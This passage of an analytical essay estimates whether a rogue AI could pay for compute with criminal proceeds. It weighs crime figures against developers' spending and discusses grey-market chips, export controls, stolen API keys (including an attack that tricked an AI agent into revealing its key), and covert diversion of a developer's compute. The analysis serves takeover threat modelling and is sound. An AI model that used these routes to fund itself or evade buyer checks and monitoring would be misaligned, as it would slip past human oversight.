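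Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit for its own. It spent about $6.6 billion on everything except serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so the computing for any run that began and ended in those months cost at most that much. A run on 100,000 B300 chips for 100 days would cost $1.7 billion at $7.19 per chip-hour. The chip count and duration are guesses, but companies do rent chips on this scale. Tencent has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 B300s in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

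The $7.19 price is the late-November figure from an index run by the startup Liquid Compute. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the same index stood at $7.72 at the end of October and $4.55 a year earlier. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price about 50% higher, $10.85 for the B300 on 28 November. At $10.85, the illustrative run would cost $2.6 billion. The same article gives $2.95 for the older H100.

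Rental prices vary even for the H100, which has been on the market for years. In mid-October the average price in actual transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A buyer who can't bargain, or doesn't want to attract attention, would presumably pay closer to the advertised price.

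### Which crime figure to use

The table compares several crime figures with the $730 billion midpoint of the four companies' forecasts and with Anthropic's computing costs of about $18 billion a year. Most of the crime figures are for 2025, so the ratios are approximate.

| Crime figure | Compared with $730 billion | Compared with $18 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Verafin, all illicit financial activity, $4.4 trillion | 6 times | About 245 times |
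| UNODC's share for transnational organised crime, available for laundering, $1.3 trillion | 1.8 times | About 70 times |
| All online crime, $50 billion to $250 billion | 7 to 34% | 3 to 14 times |
| Losses reported to the FBI, $20.9 billion | 3% | 1.2 times |
| North Korea's thefts in 2026, less the money frozen after the Binance theft, $4.7 billion | 0.6% | 26% |
| North Korea's thefts in 2025, $2.02 billion | 0.3% | 11% |
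| Akira, the highest-earning ransomware group of 2025, $150 million | 0.02% | 0.8% |

The choice of computing figure changes each ratio of criminal income to computing spending about fortyfold, while the choice of crime figure can change it by a factor of almost 30,000. Dividing Nasdaq Verafin's total by one developer's computing bill makes crime look large, while dividing one gang's takings by the spending of four of the world's richest companies makes it look small.

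The closest like-for-like comparison is between North Korea's thefts and Anthropic's computing bill, because each covers one organisation over one year. It still overstates North Korea's relative resources, because the thefts are revenue before costs, while the bill is money spent on computing. If its costs matched those in the earlier example of a $1 billion theft, North Korea would have had about $540 million to $1.5 billion left to invest from its 2025 thefts. The 2026 thefts would have left $2.2 billion to $3.7 billion, or between an eighth and a fifth of Anthropic's yearly computing bill.

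The other comparisons have narrower uses. Comparing Nasdaq Verafin's total with the four companies' spending gives some idea of whether crime as a whole is big enough to matter, since both figures cover large groups. However, criminals don't pool their money, so neither Nasdaq Verafin's total nor the FBI's can show what one operator might collect.

A developer's computing bill may also be the wrong measure of what a rogue AI would have to find, because customers pay part of it. An alternative is the amount of outside money a developer needs. OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That is 22 times what North Korea stole in 2025. By contrast, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it reached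 the front of the industry using a net $10 billion or so of investors' money.

This makes the price of joining the leaders seem low enough for a very successful criminal to pay, but a rogue AI would need crime to replace customers' money as well as investors'. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from customers who knew what they were buying, and investors and suppliers trusted it with far more than it had to use.

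### From dollars to chips

The number of chips that a sum can rent for a year is:

*chips = money / (price per hour × 8,760)*

An H100 at $2.95 an hour costs $25,842 a year, and a B300 at $7.19 an hour costs $62,984. At those prices, $100 million would rent about 3,900 H100s or 1,600 B300s for a year.

Hjalmar Wijk roughly estimates that 160 H100s can produce 15,000 tokens a second. If each copy of an AI produces 50 tokens a second, which is a guess, those chips can run 300 copies. They would cost $4.1 million a year at today's price, or $1.57 an hour for each copy, so Segerie's illustrative figure of a dollar an hour was a little low.

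| Money spent on computing | H100s for a year | B300s for a year | Copies on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3,900 | 1,600 | 7,300 |
| $1 billion | 39,000 | 16,000 | 73,000 |
| $10 billion | 390,000 | 160,000 | 730,000 |
| $100 billion | 3.9 million | 1.6 million | 7.3 million |

An operator with $100 million has far more than it needs to keep copies running, the lowest of the three yardsticks. It has a workforce of thousands but could pay for only 6 percent of the illustrative training run.

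With $1 billion, it could pay for 58 percent of that run, or train a less capable model on fewer chips. With $10 billion, it could pay for almost six such runs, or for one run and a good deal of the research needed beforehand. That sum is also more than half of Anthropic's current computing bill.

$100 billion is the only sum that approaches the highest yardstick, the leading developers' spending. It is more than five times what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year, but it is less than Meta alone plans to invest in 2026 and equals 14 percent of the four companies' total. Anthropic will soon have to pay about as much. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

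The last row of the table is less realistic than the others, because nobody could rent 1.6 million B300s at today's price. An order that large, 16 times the size of Tencent's deal with Oracle, would push up the price, and sellers would want to know who was placing it.

Holden Karnofsky's scenario of AI systems overpowering humanity through sheer numbers involves several hundred million copies. At $1.57 an hour each, 300 million copies would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, nearly as much as Nasdaq Verafin's total for all the world's illicit money. This suggests that an AI could not pay for that many copies with the proceeds of crime at present prices, though computing will probably be much cheaper by around 2036, when Karnofsky sets his scenario.

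All these sums are money available for computing. An operator that takes $1 billion by theft keeps about 27 percent of it in the low case from the earlier example and 76 percent in the high case, which changes the table as follows:

| Criminal revenue | Left to spend | H100s for a year | B300s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $27 million to $76 million | 1,000 to 3,000 | 430 to 1,200 |
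| $1 billion | $270 million to $760 million | 10,000 to 30,000 | 4,300 to 12,000 |
| $10 billion | $2.7 billion to $7.6 billion | 104,000 to 296,000 | 43,000 to 121,000 |
| $100 billion | $27 billion to $76 billion | 1 million to 3 million | 430,000 to 1.2 million |

An operator that takes $100 million can still run about 1,900 copies in the low case, so losses before the money is spent don't endanger its survival. Those losses matter more for training, because the illustrative run would require criminal revenue of $2.3 billion in the high case and $6.4 billion in the low case. North Korea took a little less than $2.3 billion in 2025. In 2026 it took enough to pay for one run even in the low case, mostly because of a single theft.

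The percentages come from a cryptocurrency theft and become less believable as the sums grow. An operator with $100 billion to launder would have more than all cryptocurrency launderers together received in 2025, which Chainalysis estimates at $82 billion.

### Cheaper ways to get computing

An operator that runs an existing model, whether its own or one a developer has published for anyone to download, doesn't have to pay for training until it wants a better model.

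Using older chips would also lower the bill, though by less than it used to. Renting an H100 costs two-fifths as much per hour as renting a B300, but the H100 does less work, and its rental price has risen 35 percent in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 costs more than it did in January. Part of the demand for older chips comes from Chinese developers who can't easily get newer ones.

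Buying may be cheaper than renting for an operator that expects to operate for a long time. An eight-chip B300 server costs $600,000 to $1.2 million, or $75,000 to $150,000 per chip, which equals 14 to 29 months' rent. The owner must also find electricity and space for the machines, and risks having the police seize them. Renting is better for an operator that may have to move at short notice.

A rogue AI could also pay to use other companies' models to write code or talk to victims. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes how the price of tokens from AI companies has fallen while chip rents have risen. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had dropped by almost 60 percent since May, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. The AI's money would therefore buy more this way than the chip table implies. But the companies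 selling access can read their customers' requests and close their accounts.

### What a buyer in the shadows pays

Chinese AI companies offer the best evidence of what happens when rich buyers can't purchase chips openly. American law bans the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so smugglers buy servers legally elsewhere and take them into the country. An eight-chip B300 server now costs about $3 million in China, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. The Chinese price has risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 22 million yuan now.

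If a rogue AI kept $268 million of a $1 billion theft and paid the Chinese price of $3 million a server, it could buy about 700 B300s. If it kept $764 million and paid $600,000 a server, the international price that Tom's Hardware reports, it could buy about 10,000, or 14 times as many.

An AI would not necessarily pay the Chinese price. The export rules target Chinese companies, and a front company in Europe or America with clean papers could try to order at the normal price. Buyers can still face costlier terms on suspicion alone. According to Tom's Hardware, a source told CNBC of a proposal that the Chinese developer Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a customer from elsewhere.

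Controls on buyers are also becoming stricter. Nvidia's list of approved buyers has cut the number of buyers in Asia by more than half, and the company requires some Southeast Asian data centres to install software that tracks its chips. It has reportedly told cloud companies to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. On 16 November the American government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Checks that expose a Chinese company using a Singaporean name could also expose an AI doing the same, although none of these measures was designed to stop a rogue AI.

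These controls partly support both Wijk and the critic who thought it would be easy to stop rogue AIs from paying for computing. Stopping determined buyers has not been easy, and they have kept getting chips in spite of the American government. But they have had to pay 2.5 to 4 times the normal price and wait several weeks or longer, and one reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that he had long been unable to get B300 servers even to rent. The buyers were also real companies with staff, bank accounts and lawyers.

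The shortage of computing power may be easing outside China. Data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers are trying to rent their chips to Americans, and some owners are selling them. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers see AI startups quietly trying to pass on capacity they rented and can't use. According to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, prices for multi-year leases have fallen a lot, but hourly rents have stayed fairly steady. A small company stuck with idle servers is probably less careful about its customers than a large cloud company with a waiting list. If so, a glut would help a rogue AI by lowering prices and weakening the checks on customers.

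### Stolen computing

An AI can also get computing without buying it. METR (2026), which tests AI agents, disclosed in August that an outside attacker had stolen one of its API keys in March. An API key is a code that lets a program use a company's AI models and charges the use to an account. A METR researcher had put an application on a server with a faulty login check. The attacker got in, asked an AI agent running there to reveal its key, and used the key for three weeks.

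Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the attacker used credits with a commercial value of about $600,000, which the developer had given to METR for free. METR therefore did not lose $600,000, but the attacker gained about that much AI work. At the percentages used above, someone would have had to steal $0.8 million to $2.2 million in cryptocurrency to buy the same amount.

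METR was slow to notice because its own tests use many tokens and nobody was billing it. A bill can reveal a theft sooner. In February, someone used a key stolen from a small Mexican company to run up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models in about two days. The company normally spent $180 a month, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

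Getting $100 million of computing in a year would take about 167 thefts the size of the one from METR. An AI could automate much of the search for targets. METR suspects that its attacker looked through newly registered websites for badly built AI applications, and the people who probed its systems in May used agents heavily. But stolen keys stop working once their owners notice. They also give access only to the models a company offers, on that company's own machines. A rogue AI could use those models, but it could not use a stolen key to run copies of itself.

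An AI would need control of the servers to divert computing. If it diverted 1 percent of Anthropic's computing without anyone noticing, it would gain about $180 million worth a year, more than Akira, the world's most profitable ransomware business, took in ransoms in 2025. It would not have to pay launderers, and stablecoin issuers would have nothing to freeze. Developers have strong reasons to watch for such diversion, and nobody has shown that an AI could keep it up for a year.

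### Against the world economy

Even the largest computing budgets are small compared with world output. The four companies' $730 billion is 0.6 percent of world GDP. A rogue AI with $10 billion would be among the large buyers of computing, but that sum is less than 0.01 percent of world GDP and would hardly show in world economic statistics.

Household wealth is the better comparison for theft, because a thief can take savings as well as income. The banks UBS and Credit Suisse put it at about $454 trillion at the end of 2022. An operator that stole $100 billion would have taken about one dollar in every 4,500. The money to pay for a takeover exists, but it is protected by being spread across a very large number of accounts, most of them small, and by the banks a thief would have to get past.

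An AI that tried to win by force might face the world's militaries, which spent $2.7 trillion in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States accounted for nearly $1 trillion of that. Nasdaq Verafin's total for illicit money is larger than world military spending, but no single criminal controls it. An operator that invested $10 billion a year would be spending about 1 percent as much as the United States, and armies also have weapons and bases bought in earlier years. An AI with so little would have to avoid competing on resources, for instance by breaking into military systems or winning over the people who control them.

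### Whether the gap is widening

Spending on data centres is growing much faster than any broad estimate of criminal income. The four companies invested 93 percent more in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. If that forecast covers roughly the same companies, its upper figure is 59 percent above their 2026 spending.

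If illicit financial activity keeps growing at 19.2 percent a year, the rate Nasdaq Verafin gives, it would be 7.2 times the companies' spending in 2026 and 5.4 times in 2027. That rate is probably too high. At 5 percent, the ratio would fall from 6.3 in 2026 to 4.2 in 2027. At either rate, illicit financial activity would grow more slowly than the companies' spending.

This may not last, because the same companies are now borrowing heavily, and Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter. Hospodářské noviny's *Sledujeme první větší trhliny v AI boomu* argues that investors already expect that growth in this spending has peaked.

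The cost of training the most capable models has been rising faster still. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar rises by 49 percent. Dividing 5 by 1.49 suggests that the cost of a frontier training run, and so the money a thief would need to pay for one, more than triples each year.

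The same improvement in chips should also benefit an operator that only wants to keep an existing model running. An improvement of 49 percent a year halves the cost of a fixed amount of computing in less than two years. In 2026, however, rents rose. Renting a B300 for a year now costs $63,000, up 58 percent from about $40,000 in late 2025. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 percent in 2025, and North Korea's thefts by 51 percent, so a criminal whose income grew at either rate could have rented fewer of these chips than a year before.
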